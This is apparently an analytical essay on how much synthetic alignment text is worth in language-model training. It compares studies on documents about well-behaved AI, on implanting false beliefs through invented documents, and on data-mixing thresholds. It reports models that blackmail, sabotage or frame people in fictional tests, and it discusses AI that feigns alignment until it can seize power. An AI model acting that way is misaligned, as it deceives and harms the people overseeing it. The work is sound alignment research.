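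The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. Post-training here means fine-tuning followed by preference training, and the system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The last two rows show additional models trained on only 500 million tokens of the documents, either during midtraining or during a further billion tokens of training after it.

| Documents added | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after, with system prompt | Articles, after, without system prompt |
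|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 | 34 | 35 |
| None, and AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 31 |
| Misaligned AI throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 27 |
| Aligned AI throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Aligned AI in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 | 24 |
| Aligned AI at the very end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Random guessing would give a rate of 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent shows almost no preference. The aligned documents may have helped partly by making clear which answer counts as good behaviour. But a better ability to answer questions can't explain the whole effect, because misaligned documents at the very end of training pushed the model's choices the other way, raising the rate to 74 per cent.

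The timing results give a rough estimate of how much more effective late tokens are. After post-training, and with the system prompt, 500 million tokens at the very end did as well as 5.5 billion spread throughout training, so one late token was as effective as up to 11 spread ones. The true ratio could be lower, because Tice and colleagues did not test whether fewer documents spread throughout training would have been enough. Each row also comes from a single training run, and the reported margins of error cover only variation in question wording and order.

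The effect of misaligned documents depended on when they were added. Spreading them throughout training lowered the rate after post-training from 34 to 21 per cent, while adding them only in midtraining raised it to 42 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they have no firm explanation.

The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49 per cent to 45 when aligned documents were included throughout, and to 47 when they were added late. Including them throughout lowered scores on science questions and physical reasoning by 11 points each. Factual knowledge scores fell by 6 points in the late versions, although the researchers describe factual knowledge as largely unchanged. Without repeated runs, it isn't possible to tell how much of these drops is due to chance.

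Good ordinary training can achieve a similar result on this test. OLMo 2, an older 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute trained without any of these documents, made the misaligned choice in 8 per cent of cases with the system prompt and 17 per cent without it.

### How many independent lessons?

On average, there were 2,815 aligned documents for each of the 2,671 article questions, or about 7.5 million in total. Documents about the same scenario describe the same choice and the same outcome, so each scenario is a cluster. The reference unit is a document about a scenario drawn independently from all those that an AI might face. Kish's clustering formula then gives

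effective number of documents = 7,500,000 / (1 + 2,814 × ρ)

where ρ measures how much more alike two documents about the same scenario are than two documents about different ones, in what a model can learn from them. Nobody has measured ρ here, so the table gives a range. It also shows the result for 123 documents per scenario, the number in the December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining*.

| Intraclass correlation | Effective number with 123 per scenario | Effective number with 2,815 per scenario |
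|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 148,000 | 258,000 |
| 0.05 | 46,000 | 53,000 |
| 0.2 | 12,900 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| 1 | 2,671 | 2,671 |

Unless ρ is very small, 23 times as many documents add almost nothing. The draft, which used 123 documents per scenario, all in midtraining, provides a rough check. Before post-training, its model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 41 to 4 per cent, at least as large a drop as in the final version. After post-training, however, the model still made the misaligned choice in 24 per cent of cases with the system prompt, compared with 9 per cent in the final version. The two versions also differ in their prompts, filtering and timing of the documents, so comparing them cannot determine ρ.

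The final version contains another hint that fewer documents would be enough. Tice and colleagues tested the models after every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, about 84 million of which came from synthetic documents. The rates typically reached their final level relatively early.

The scenarios are not independent either. They come from 136 articles, with about 20 scenarios per article, and one model wrote them all. If scenarios from the same article had a correlation of 0.2, the 2,671 scenarios would be equivalent to about 565 independent ones. A developer with money for another million documents should therefore spend it on new kinds of situations from new sources before paying for more versions of the old ones.

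The same correction applies to the test, because its 1,503 textbook questions come from ten chapters of one book. If the correlation within chapters were 0.1, the questions would be worth about 94 independent ones, and a rate of 40 per cent would have a typical error of 5 percentage points. The drop from 40 to 6 per cent is far too large for an error of that size to explain.

### Objections to the test

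Readers of the December draft suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the questions. The held-out questions only partly address this concern, because the same model wrote both sets and both are about topics such as deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues accept that similarity may be the main reason these documents worked better than the fiction they also tried.

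The format is also narrow. The models chose between two letters, and midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise them with this format. A model that picks the right letter might still behave badly in a long task with real tools. The researchers reply that models this small cannot carry out such tasks, and that they preferred to use their computing power to compare several kinds of data. They checked the questions on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned answer less than 1 per cent of the time when answering as a harmless assistant, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. So the questions have recognisable answers, but they are too easy to measure any improvement in a model as strong as GPT-5.2.

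A more basic criticism concerns what such documents could ever teach. Suppose a model has to judge whether the AI in its training text is sincere or only pretending until it can safely act otherwise. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before × P(text if sincere) / P(text if pretending)

If both kinds of AI would behave identically in every document, the last factor is 1, so even a billion documents leave the odds unchanged and have an effective sample size of zero for this question. One proposed solution is to write about AI systems that had many safe opportunities to seize power over a long period and never took them, which is less likely if they were pretending. This helps only if a pretender would eventually seize power in a situation the documents describe. It is also unclear how closely training resembles Bayesian reasoning.

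Another reader argued that a capable AI might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, whatever it has read about other AIs. The researchers agreed that this is a separate and serious risk. They replied that if a model still seeks power after developers remove the bad role models from its training text, that would be clearer evidence that it isn't just imitating them. They also hope that a better starting point would make a model less likely to acquire bad goals early in post-training.

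The documents did not prevent a known problem, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful advice about one subject makes it misaligned on others. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and every one became misaligned on unrelated questions too. The differences between the models persisted after harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The December draft had reported that such harmless training made models revert to their earlier behaviour, but the researchers withdrew that claim after repeating the test with far more data.

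The study's results can't be used to estimate how many ordinary safety examples would have the same effect as one document. The documents are about an AI that deceives people or escapes their control, while the safety examples, taken from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, are mostly about users who ask for dangerous or toxic content. Post-training was therefore unlikely to do well on this test, and it slightly raised the aligned model's rate when there was no system prompt. For a fair comparison, both kinds of data have to address the same problem.

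### Documents and answers about animal welfare

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared training on documents with training on question-and-answer pairs, all favourable to animals. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either about 3,000 documents or about 3,000 pairs, and had another model grade its answers to 26 questions. The model scored 77 per cent when trained on the documents and 40 per cent when trained on the pairs.

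The documents were clearly better than the answers per example. The comparison per token is much less clear, because the model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents but only 0.19 million tokens of answers, or about 27 times as many tokens of documents. The researchers did not match the number of tokens, so they cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the amount.

The advantage also faded quickly. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 48 and 42 per cent, and after 5,000 they were both 52. The score of the model trained on pairs rose even though none of the new examples were about animals, which suggests that the test partly measures general skill at answering questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report a very small margin of error for their standard model, based on 30 runs of each of the 26 questions, but those 780 answers form only 26 clusters.

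In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, a large difference remained after more than two million fine-tuning examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain this. They added their documents to a model already trained as an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before assistant training. The amounts also differ, by a factor of about 100 even for the models trained on the documents only in midtraining.

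The animal study also shows that one can infer little about ρ from the wording of the texts. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, two documents scored 0.48 on average, and two question-and-answer pairs scored 0.21. If 0.48 were the intraclass correlation across the whole set, 3,000 documents would have an effective sample size of about two. Yet training on them changed the model's answers a great deal. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had repeated key phrases on purpose, and similar wording can strengthen one lesson even when it adds no new ones.

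### Improvement per token at Anthropic

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares alignment datasets aimed at the same failure. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests that gave them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet 4 committed blackmail or sabotage, or framed someone for a crime, in 22 per cent of cases, averaged over three such tests. The researchers fine-tuned it on different datasets and measured the rate again.

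| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which it also reasons about its values | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

One token of advice therefore had about the same effect on the rate of misaligned actions as 28 tokens of situations resembling the test. This is the closest result so far to an exchange rate for alignment text.

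The figure of 28 is imprecise because both rates are close to zero. Between 29 and 85 million tokens, the rate was roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data. If the true rate with the advice were 1.5 per cent, matching it would take about 57 million tokens of the other data, and the exchange rate would be 19. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, the exchange rate would be 57.

The exchange rate also depends on the test. On a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better than the one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on those situations did not reduce misalignment on such held-out measures, so the extra tokens helped little or not at all on them. This is a case of selection on inputs where the training data do not cover the target.

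The content of the advice mattered more than its length. To make the dataset, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to agree with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples work best when they include the reasons for an action. Each token also took more work to produce because every answer went through several rounds, and this work isn't reflected in a count of training tokens.

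Texts about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in a model trained from an earlier stage. The benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of the stories was written with the blackmail tests in mind.

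Fiction had a much smaller effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. One of its collections had 881 million tokens but only 5,219 works, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. That is about 169,000 tokens per work, compared with 2,500 for Anthropic's stories. Tice and colleagues suspect that most of the tokens described plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories instead narrate how the character reaches its decisions. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the models and tests also differ.

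### When fine-tuning contradicts the documents

Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on expectations from pretraining. That would explain why documents can have a large effect when later training doesn't cover a subject. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later training does cover it.

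Researchers invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and wrote documents in which dispatchers either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one kind of document, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model midtrained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 13 per cent when the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter.

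The paper gives the length of these 164 examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, so each of their tokens outweighed at least 2,400 tokens of documents. This ratio doesn't show how many document tokens one fine-tuning token could replace when building good behaviour, because the two sets of data pushed the model in opposite directions. The ratio is less surprising because the other 8,028 fine-tuning examples were equally compatible with both motives. Only the 164 examples indicated which motive to follow, and all of them favoured profit.

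Documents were also a weak substitute for missing examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in one with 27 billion parameters. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules instead of demonstrating them. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading laboratories, and their fine-tuning was much shorter than a full post-training process.

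In conversation, the model that had switched to profit still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it. A developer who only asks the model about its values would therefore miss the change. They also have to test what the model does when following the rules means giving something up.

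## Whether the number or the share of special documents decides

In the experiment with documents about well-behaved AI, they made up about 1 per cent of a 550-billion-token corpus. Leading developers train on many trillions of tokens. To repeat the experiment at that scale, developers would have to decide whether to add the same number of documents or the same percentage.

Suppose 5 billion tokens of special documents have the desired effect in a corpus of 500 billion, and the developer then collects ten times as much web text for a model of the same size. If the effect depends on the number of documents, 5 billion tokens are still enough, although they are now only 0.1 per cent of the corpus. If it depends on their share, the developer needs 50 billion, and the original 5 billion would achieve only what half a billion did before. The truth could also lie in between:

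tokens needed ∝ (corpus size)^s

Here s is 0 if only the number of special documents matters and 1 if only their share does. With s = 0.5, the developer would need about 16 billion tokens. Training on the old documents ten times is a poor substitute for writing new ones, because repeated text loses value.

### The mixing threshold

The clearest evidence that the share decides comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed web text with biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The wording varied each time a biography appeared. The test was whether the model could complete a sentence about a named person with the right fact.

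A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, which included 320,000 biographies repeated many times. When biographies made up 10 to 25 per cent of the text, the model learned almost none of them. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share exceeded 30 per cent. For a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from near zero when biographies made up 30 per cent of the text to 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent.

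Training for longer barely helped. Gu and colleagues extended the small model's run at a 20 per cent share to 512 billion tokens. By then each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and the model's accuracy was still near zero. In the 32-billion-token run with a 40 per cent share, the model learned some of the biographies after only about 400 appearances each, so the number of exposures alone can't explain the difference.

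Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to the model's limited capacity, since training favours storing whatever information lowers the total loss most. Let r be the share of special text, p the frequency of each fact within it, and M the model's capacity. The loss on web text falls with capacity as A/M^α.

1. Using one more unit of capacity for biographies lowers the total loss by r × p.
2. Using it for web text lowers the total loss by (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1). This gain shrinks as M grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns.
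3. Biographies are worth storing only if the first gain is larger than the second.

When r is small, a fact's overall frequency in the corpus, r × p, therefore has to exceed a threshold proportional to

1/M^(α+1)

The change is abrupt because all the biographies are equally frequent and so become worth storing at about the same point. Below that point the model doesn't store them, even if it has enough capacity for all of them.

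To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues varied how often different biographies appeared and found the rarest ones that models of each size could learn. The threshold frequency fell with model size M as M^−1.152, compared with the M^−1.283 predicted from the loss curve for web text. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times as rare. They also studied three families of published models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency, and again found that larger models had learned facts that were less popular.

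The theory suggested discarding some of the special data, because with fewer biographies in the same share of the text, each appears more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with 1.28 million biographies, at a share low enough to preserve general ability. When they kept a quarter of the biographies, the model answered 24 per cent of questions about the full set, which is nearly everything in the part they kept. Keeping 56 per cent raised accuracy to 40 per cent, but at 62.5 per cent it fell back to almost zero. Another remedy was to restate facts briefly, so that each appeared more often per token. On real biographies from Wikipedia, adding short versions equal to 30 per cent of the original tokens raised the number of learned facts twentyfold.

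These remedies need some care when applied to alignment data. A model can't work out one invented person's birthplace from another's, so the biographies compete for capacity. But thousands of documents in which an AI refuses to deceive people all teach much the same lesson, and dropping the varied ones could make that lesson narrower. Gu and colleagues also expect the threshold to be less visible in mixed collections, where some things are easier to learn than others, but they found a similar threshold for one simple skill, calculating the slope of a line.

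### The same insertions in a larger corpus

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the experiment with tenfold more web text. The researchers inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with each text appearing between 1 and 256 times. The insertions came to about 80 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger.

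At the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model memorized the texts less well when trained on the larger corpus on nearly all the tests, so the number of copies alone did not determine the result. If only the share mattered, the larger corpus would need exactly five times as many copies to get the same result. The experiment was too coarse to confirm this, because the number of copies mostly rose in fourfold steps.

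The reason here may be forgetting rather than limited capacity. A larger corpus puts more text between one copy and the next, so the model has more time to forget. Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models in which all the insertions came during one quarter of the run. The final model had forgotten the insertions if they came in the first quarter, but it retained more if they came in the last quarter than if they were spread throughout the run. Larger models again needed fewer copies.

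### Teaching a fact with a fixed number of documents

Other evidence favours the number of special documents over their share. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that nearly the same number of documents changed models' behaviour across a range of model and corpus sizes.

Studies that teach a model a new fact support the same conclusion. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model typically began to treat the claim as true between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. It needed more documents for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity.

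Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 8,000 and mixed in web text. The model still believed the documents' claim, as expected if number decides, but the added text weakened traces of the claim in how the model processed unrelated material. In another test, mixing in an equal amount of web text made the model less likely to bring up the claim where it didn't belong. The model's acceptance of the claim seems to have depended mostly on the number of documents, though how readily the claim came to mind depended partly on their share.

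Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, training instilled the false beliefs in larger models at least as strongly as in smaller ones. With the number of training steps fixed, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked equally well for plausible claims. For one implausible claim, however, cutting the set from 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 reduced the rate of belief from 80 to 50 per cent.

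*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also uses 10,000 documents per fact in its main experiments. In a variant with 200 to 500 documents per fact, arguing against the belief weakened it more easily. But this variant also tied each fact to a statement in the prompt, so the smaller number of documents may not be the cause.

All of this was fine-tuning, in which the special documents come last and make up a large part of the text. It shows that a few thousand documents can change what a finished model accepts, even after it has read trillions of tokens, but the same documents might not work if a developer scattered them through those trillions.

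### Elasticity

A developer also needs the effect to survive later training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that how well it survives depends on the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, which consist of a large pretraining set, a smaller alignment set and a small amount of new data. Let k be the size of the pretraining set divided by that of the alignment set. By their theorem, as new data are added, compression of the alignment set changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining set. For Olmo 3's pretraining and fine-tuning data, k is roughly 300.

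The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The vocabulary has only two tokens.
- The model captures the start of every text perfectly, up to a length that grows with its size.
- The three datasets are independent, and the probabilities of different texts in each follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, known as a Pareto distribution.
- The alignment set is far smaller than the pretraining set and far larger than the new data.
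- The model trains on all three sets together.

The last assumption matters most, because developers train on one set after another. The factor k also follows from a shorter argument, which reveals a problem with the theorem:

1. Before the new data arrive, the model compresses the pretraining and alignment sets together as well as it can, so their total length is at a minimum.
2. Near a minimum, a small change in the model leaves the total almost the same.
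3. Therefore k × (change per pretraining token) + (change per alignment token) is approximately 0.

The change per alignment token is indeed k times as large, but it has the opposite sign, so one set gets worse only if the other gets better. Ji and colleagues' proof drops a term as large as the result, which leads them to state incorrectly that both sets change in the same direction. Whether the alignment set gets better or worse depends on what the new data contain, and the ratio of the sets' sizes doesn't determine it.

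The theorem also gives only a ratio between two changes, and its formulas show that both shrink as the pretraining set grows. A developer therefore can't use it to predict how much alignment data will survive a given amount of later training, and the case for elasticity has to rest on the experiments.

### Experiments on reverting to pretrained behaviour

To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models and saved three snapshots of each during training. They then trained earlier snapshots on answers from later ones, and later snapshots on answers from earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by as little as 0.0002. This may not show that models tend to revert towards their pretrained state, since answers from an earlier snapshot could be easier to predict.

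The other experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the first training started higher but fell faster, and the decline then levelled off. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained on negative reviews before positive ones.

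They repeated the test with snapshots of TinyLlama taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The more pretraining the model had received, the faster it lost the new behaviour at first. The number of alignment examples stayed the same while their share of all training data fell, so this result supports the view that durability depends on share. Larger models also reverted faster. If durability depended on share alone, a developer who expanded pretraining tenfold would need ten times the alignment data to maintain it, but the experiments show only the direction of the effect.

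*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea of elasticity from whole datasets to individual examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, replace the ratio of dataset sizes with a formula for what happens at each training step. Let a be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, and for a single token,

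change in a ∝ a(1 − a) × (drive − a × C₁ + (1 − a) × C₂)

The drive is positive if the new data favour aligned answers and negative if they favour misaligned ones. C₁ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different aligned answers. It is 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer and close to 0 if it gives many different ones. C₂ is the same sum for misaligned answers.

Suppose a is 0.9, C₂ is 0.1 and the new data have nothing to do with safety, so the drive is about zero. If the model has learned one stock refusal and C₁ is 0.8, the bracket is −0.71. If it has learned varied refusals and C₁ is 0.2, the bracket is −0.17, so the pull away from alignment is about a quarter as strong.

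Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from answers that followed a single template to answers in many styles. The more varied sets produced safer models. These models also lost their safety more slowly during later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions. A rule based only on dataset size can't account for this difference.

Huang and colleagues also found that models they had trained to be misaligned returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data. They then aligned models for different lengths of time, reversed the alignment until all had about the same safety score as before it began, and aligned them again. The models with the longest first round learned fastest in the second, so some effect of the first round remained after the behaviour was lost. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain why models with the same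 score should differ.

The researchers did not measure the formula's terms directly in these models, and they studied only fine-tuning on limited data. It is unknown whether the formula holds for a leading developer's full training process.

### A possible reconciliation

The results fit together reasonably well if the outcome depends on how much text competes with the special documents, when the model trains on that text, and how much the model can store. This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies varied all three factors.

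**Competing text.** Suppose n documents show behaviour A in some situation, and a fraction w of the D documents in the web corpus show behaviour B in the same situation. A model that simply matches the frequencies will choose A with probability

n / (n + w × D)

Suppose 10,000 special documents show A and are added to a web corpus of a billion documents. If one web document in 10 million shows B, the probability of A is 99 per cent, and it is still 91 per cent after the web corpus grows tenfold. If one in 10,000 shows B, the same growth lowers the probability of A from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. If none shows B, the size of the corpus makes no difference. So a fixed number of special documents should be enough for a narrow behaviour that very few web documents deal with, while for a broad behaviour that many web documents contradict, the special documents' share of the corpus should matter.

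Slocum and colleagues' results suggest the same, although real models do more than match frequencies. The higher the probability a model assigned to a false claim before training, the more fully it adopted the claim afterwards. This initial probability explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation on most of their tests.

By this reasoning, the effect of documents about well-behaved AI should depend on their share, because ten times as much web text would contain about ten times as many stories and articles about AI systems that misbehave. Their share should be measured against those stories and articles, which are a small part of all the text. A developer might therefore benefit as much from removing some of those stories and articles as from adding documents about well-behaved AI, although in *Alignment Pretraining* adding documents worked much better than filtering.

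A document's share of the whole corpus probably matters less than its share of what the model has read recently. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents added late in training worked better in the final billion tokens, where they made up half the text, than in midtraining, where they made up 1 per cent. The two models differed in both timing and local share, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. If a developer keeps the last stage the same length, a tenfold increase in earlier web text may hardly change the immediate effect of documents placed in that last stage. Ji and colleagues' results suggest the extra web text could still make the effect less durable.

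*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models whose safety data began after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of a 600-billion-token run. Starting after 20 to 60 per cent often, but not always, produced the safest models and the ones that stayed safest after fine-tuning on harmless data. A later start presumably also meant less safety data in total, so a higher number or share of safety documents did not guarantee a better result.

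Developers usually enlarge the model along with the corpus, which can make a threshold that depends on the share of special documents look as if it depends on their number. In Gu and colleagues' smallest setting, the threshold of about 30 per cent corresponds to some 300 appearances of each biography in 32 billion tokens. At the same frequency, a corpus of 320 billion tokens would contain 3,000 appearances. But a model ten times as large can learn facts 14 times as rare, so it would need only about 210. The required number can therefore stay nearly constant as model and corpus grow, even if the threshold depends on frequency. This calculation applies the measured exponent to a different set of biographies and assumes that 210 appearances are enough to learn from, which the model's larger capacity does not guarantee.

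*Alignment Pretraining* leaves open whether a fixed number of special documents would still be enough for much larger models. Three training runs of one model could begin to answer this. The first would repeat the original mixture, the second would combine the same special documents with ten times as much web text, and the third would use ten times as much of both. If the second run matched the first, the number of special documents would decide the result, but if only the third did, their share of the mixture would. Researchers would have to test each model before and after the same post-training, because the answer could differ.

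## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to size a dataset

The seven cases use different units and tests, so nobody can multiply the exchange rates below together or rank them.

| Case | Reference unit | Error measured | Exchange rate | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | a person chosen at random | mean squared error of a national average | 2.3 million poll responses for about 400 random ones | when the question changes, for instance to a ranking of states |
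| Corrupted text | a clean token | loss on new text | 2 tokens of a half-corrupted corpus for 1, up to a billion tokens | at 10 billion tokens, where it takes about 3 |
| Repeated text | a fresh token from the same source | loss on new text | about 1 token on second reading for 1 | after many passes, when the model can end up worse than after one |
| Preference labels | a verdict from a random person | variance of the estimated preference | 100,000 labels from 40 people for about 800 | on questions of fact, and for tastes the whole pool shares |
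| Small fine-tuning sets | a randomly drawn safety example | share of attacks that succeed | 1 selected example for 1.2 to 1.6 | where the curve is flat, and for needless refusals |
| Alignment documents | a token of text resembling the test | rate of misaligned actions | 1 token of advice for about 28 | on broader tests, where more test-like text hardly helps |
| Special documents in a corpus ten times larger | a document in the original corpus | whether the model learns the content | between 1 and 10 documents for 1 | below a threshold share, where the model learns almost nothing |

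Four of these rates come from training runs. The 400 and the 800 depend on assumed correlations, and the last row gives only a range that probably contains the answer.

### Noisy data and biased data

The most important difference among the cases is whether the worse data is only noisier than the reference data or wrong in a consistent direction. An unbiased example with k times the reference variance is worth 1/k of a reference example at any dataset size, so it is a good buy if it costs less than 1/k of the reference price.

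With a bias of b, the mean squared error is b² + σ²/n, so n observations are worth

σ² / (b² + σ²/n)

reference observations, and never more than σ²/b². Take a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, so that σ² is 0.25, and a source that is off by five percentage points, so that b is 0.05. Then 100 observations are worth 50, 1,000 are worth 91, and a million are worth just under 100. With a bias of 2.5 points the limit is 400, as in the polls.

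Flipped labels with a known error rate and noisy source sentences in a translation set add noise but no bias. Polls, noisy target sentences, and AI judges that prefer long answers introduce bias. Labels from 40 annotators have a limit that looks like the effect of bias, but the developer can raise it by hiring more people from the same population. Repeated text doesn't fit either group, because some repeated runs ended worse than a single pass, which neither noise nor a constant bias can explain.

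A small pilot can make biased data look merely noisy. In the example with a bias of five points, 20 observations are worth 17 unbiased ones, so they seem like a good buy at half the price. But bias accounts for half of the error at 100 observations and nearly all of it at 10,000. Similarly, the full harm from the half-corrupted web text in *Scaling Laws Revisited* appeared only at the largest size.

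### Adding a biased source to a good one

Developers rarely have to choose between sources, since they can train on both. The simplest rule for valuing the combination comes from estimating a single average. Suppose we have n_c unbiased curated observations and n_w noisy ones with bias b, all with variance σ², and we take a weighted average of the two groups' means.

1. The curated average has mean squared error σ²/n_c. The noisy one has b² + σ²/n_w.
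2. If the noisy average gets weight λ and the two samples are independent, the combined error is λ² × (b² + σ²/n_w) + (1 − λ)² × σ²/n_c.
3. This is smallest when each average has a weight proportional to 1 divided by its own error. The combined error is then 1 / (n_c/σ² + 1/(b² + σ²/n_w)).
4. A curated sample of size n has error σ²/n. Setting the two errors equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size.

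effective sample size = n_c + σ² / (b² + σ²/n_w)

The noisy data adds exactly its own effective sample size to the total. With σ² = 0.25 and b = 0.05, it adds at most 100 effective observations, however much of it there is. That is a large gain for a developer with 20 curated observations and a small one for a developer with 1,000.

The rule holds only with the best weights, whereas ordinary training counts every example equally. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, give the error for equal weights too, and from it we can calculate what 1,000 curated observations are worth after adding biased ones:

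| Biased observations added | Worth with the best weights | Worth with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,050 | 1,008 |
| 1,000 | 1,091 | 333 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

If all observations are weighted equally, adding the million biased ones removes nine tenths of the value of the curated ones. The best weighting gives the biased observations 9 per cent of the total weight, although they make up 99.9 per cent of the data. Meng similarly advises giving small, good sources far more weight than their size suggests.

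For trained models, Jain and colleagues propose a more general formula,

excess error ≈ α² × S_∞ + [α² × (S_m − S_∞)^(1/β) + (1 − α)² × C_n^(1/β)]^β

where α is the weight of the cheaper source, S_m is the excess error after training on m of its examples alone, S_∞ is the level at which that error stops falling, C_n is the excess error after training on n good examples alone, and β describes how fast errors fall with more data. With β = 1 it is the same as step 2. They tested it on several tasks, including judging whether film reviews from one website were positive with the help of reviews from another. With a well-chosen weight, the combined data gave better results than either source alone. With equal weights, adding more of the second source could make the model worse.

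The best weight depends on b, which the developer usually doesn't know. The difference between the two averages gives an estimate of b, but Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that it is at least as uncertain as the curated average. For a single quantity, no method of combining the sources is better than the curated data alone at every bias. In one of their simulations, weights based on the estimated bias helped when the true bias was below about two standard errors of the curated average. They did the most harm at roughly three to five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to matter but hard to detect. With 1,000 curated observations, a bias of five points is about three standard errors.

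Jain and colleagues are more optimistic because they study many quantities at once. With three or more, the total error can be lowered whatever the bias, a classical result due to the statistician Charles Stein. But Oberst and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee an improvement in any particular quantity. A developer who cares about one safety behaviour could get a model that is better on average but worse on that behaviour. The safest way to choose the weight is therefore to test on held-out curated examples of that behaviour.

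### Substitutes and complements

The combination rule assumes that both sources measure the same thing, so it gives absurd results for web text and alignment data. Under the rule, a thousand curated examples would keep their full value even with no web text to teach the model language. If web text differed from the wanted behaviour by 50 percentage points, the limit σ²/b² would be 1, so trillions of tokens would be worth one curated example.

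Two sources of data are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements when each is more useful alongside the other. Pretraining data and curated examples are complements, because curated examples work largely by bringing out behaviour that pretraining has already made possible. Hernandez and colleagues measured a similar effect, in which pretraining on English multiplied the value of a small set of Python code.

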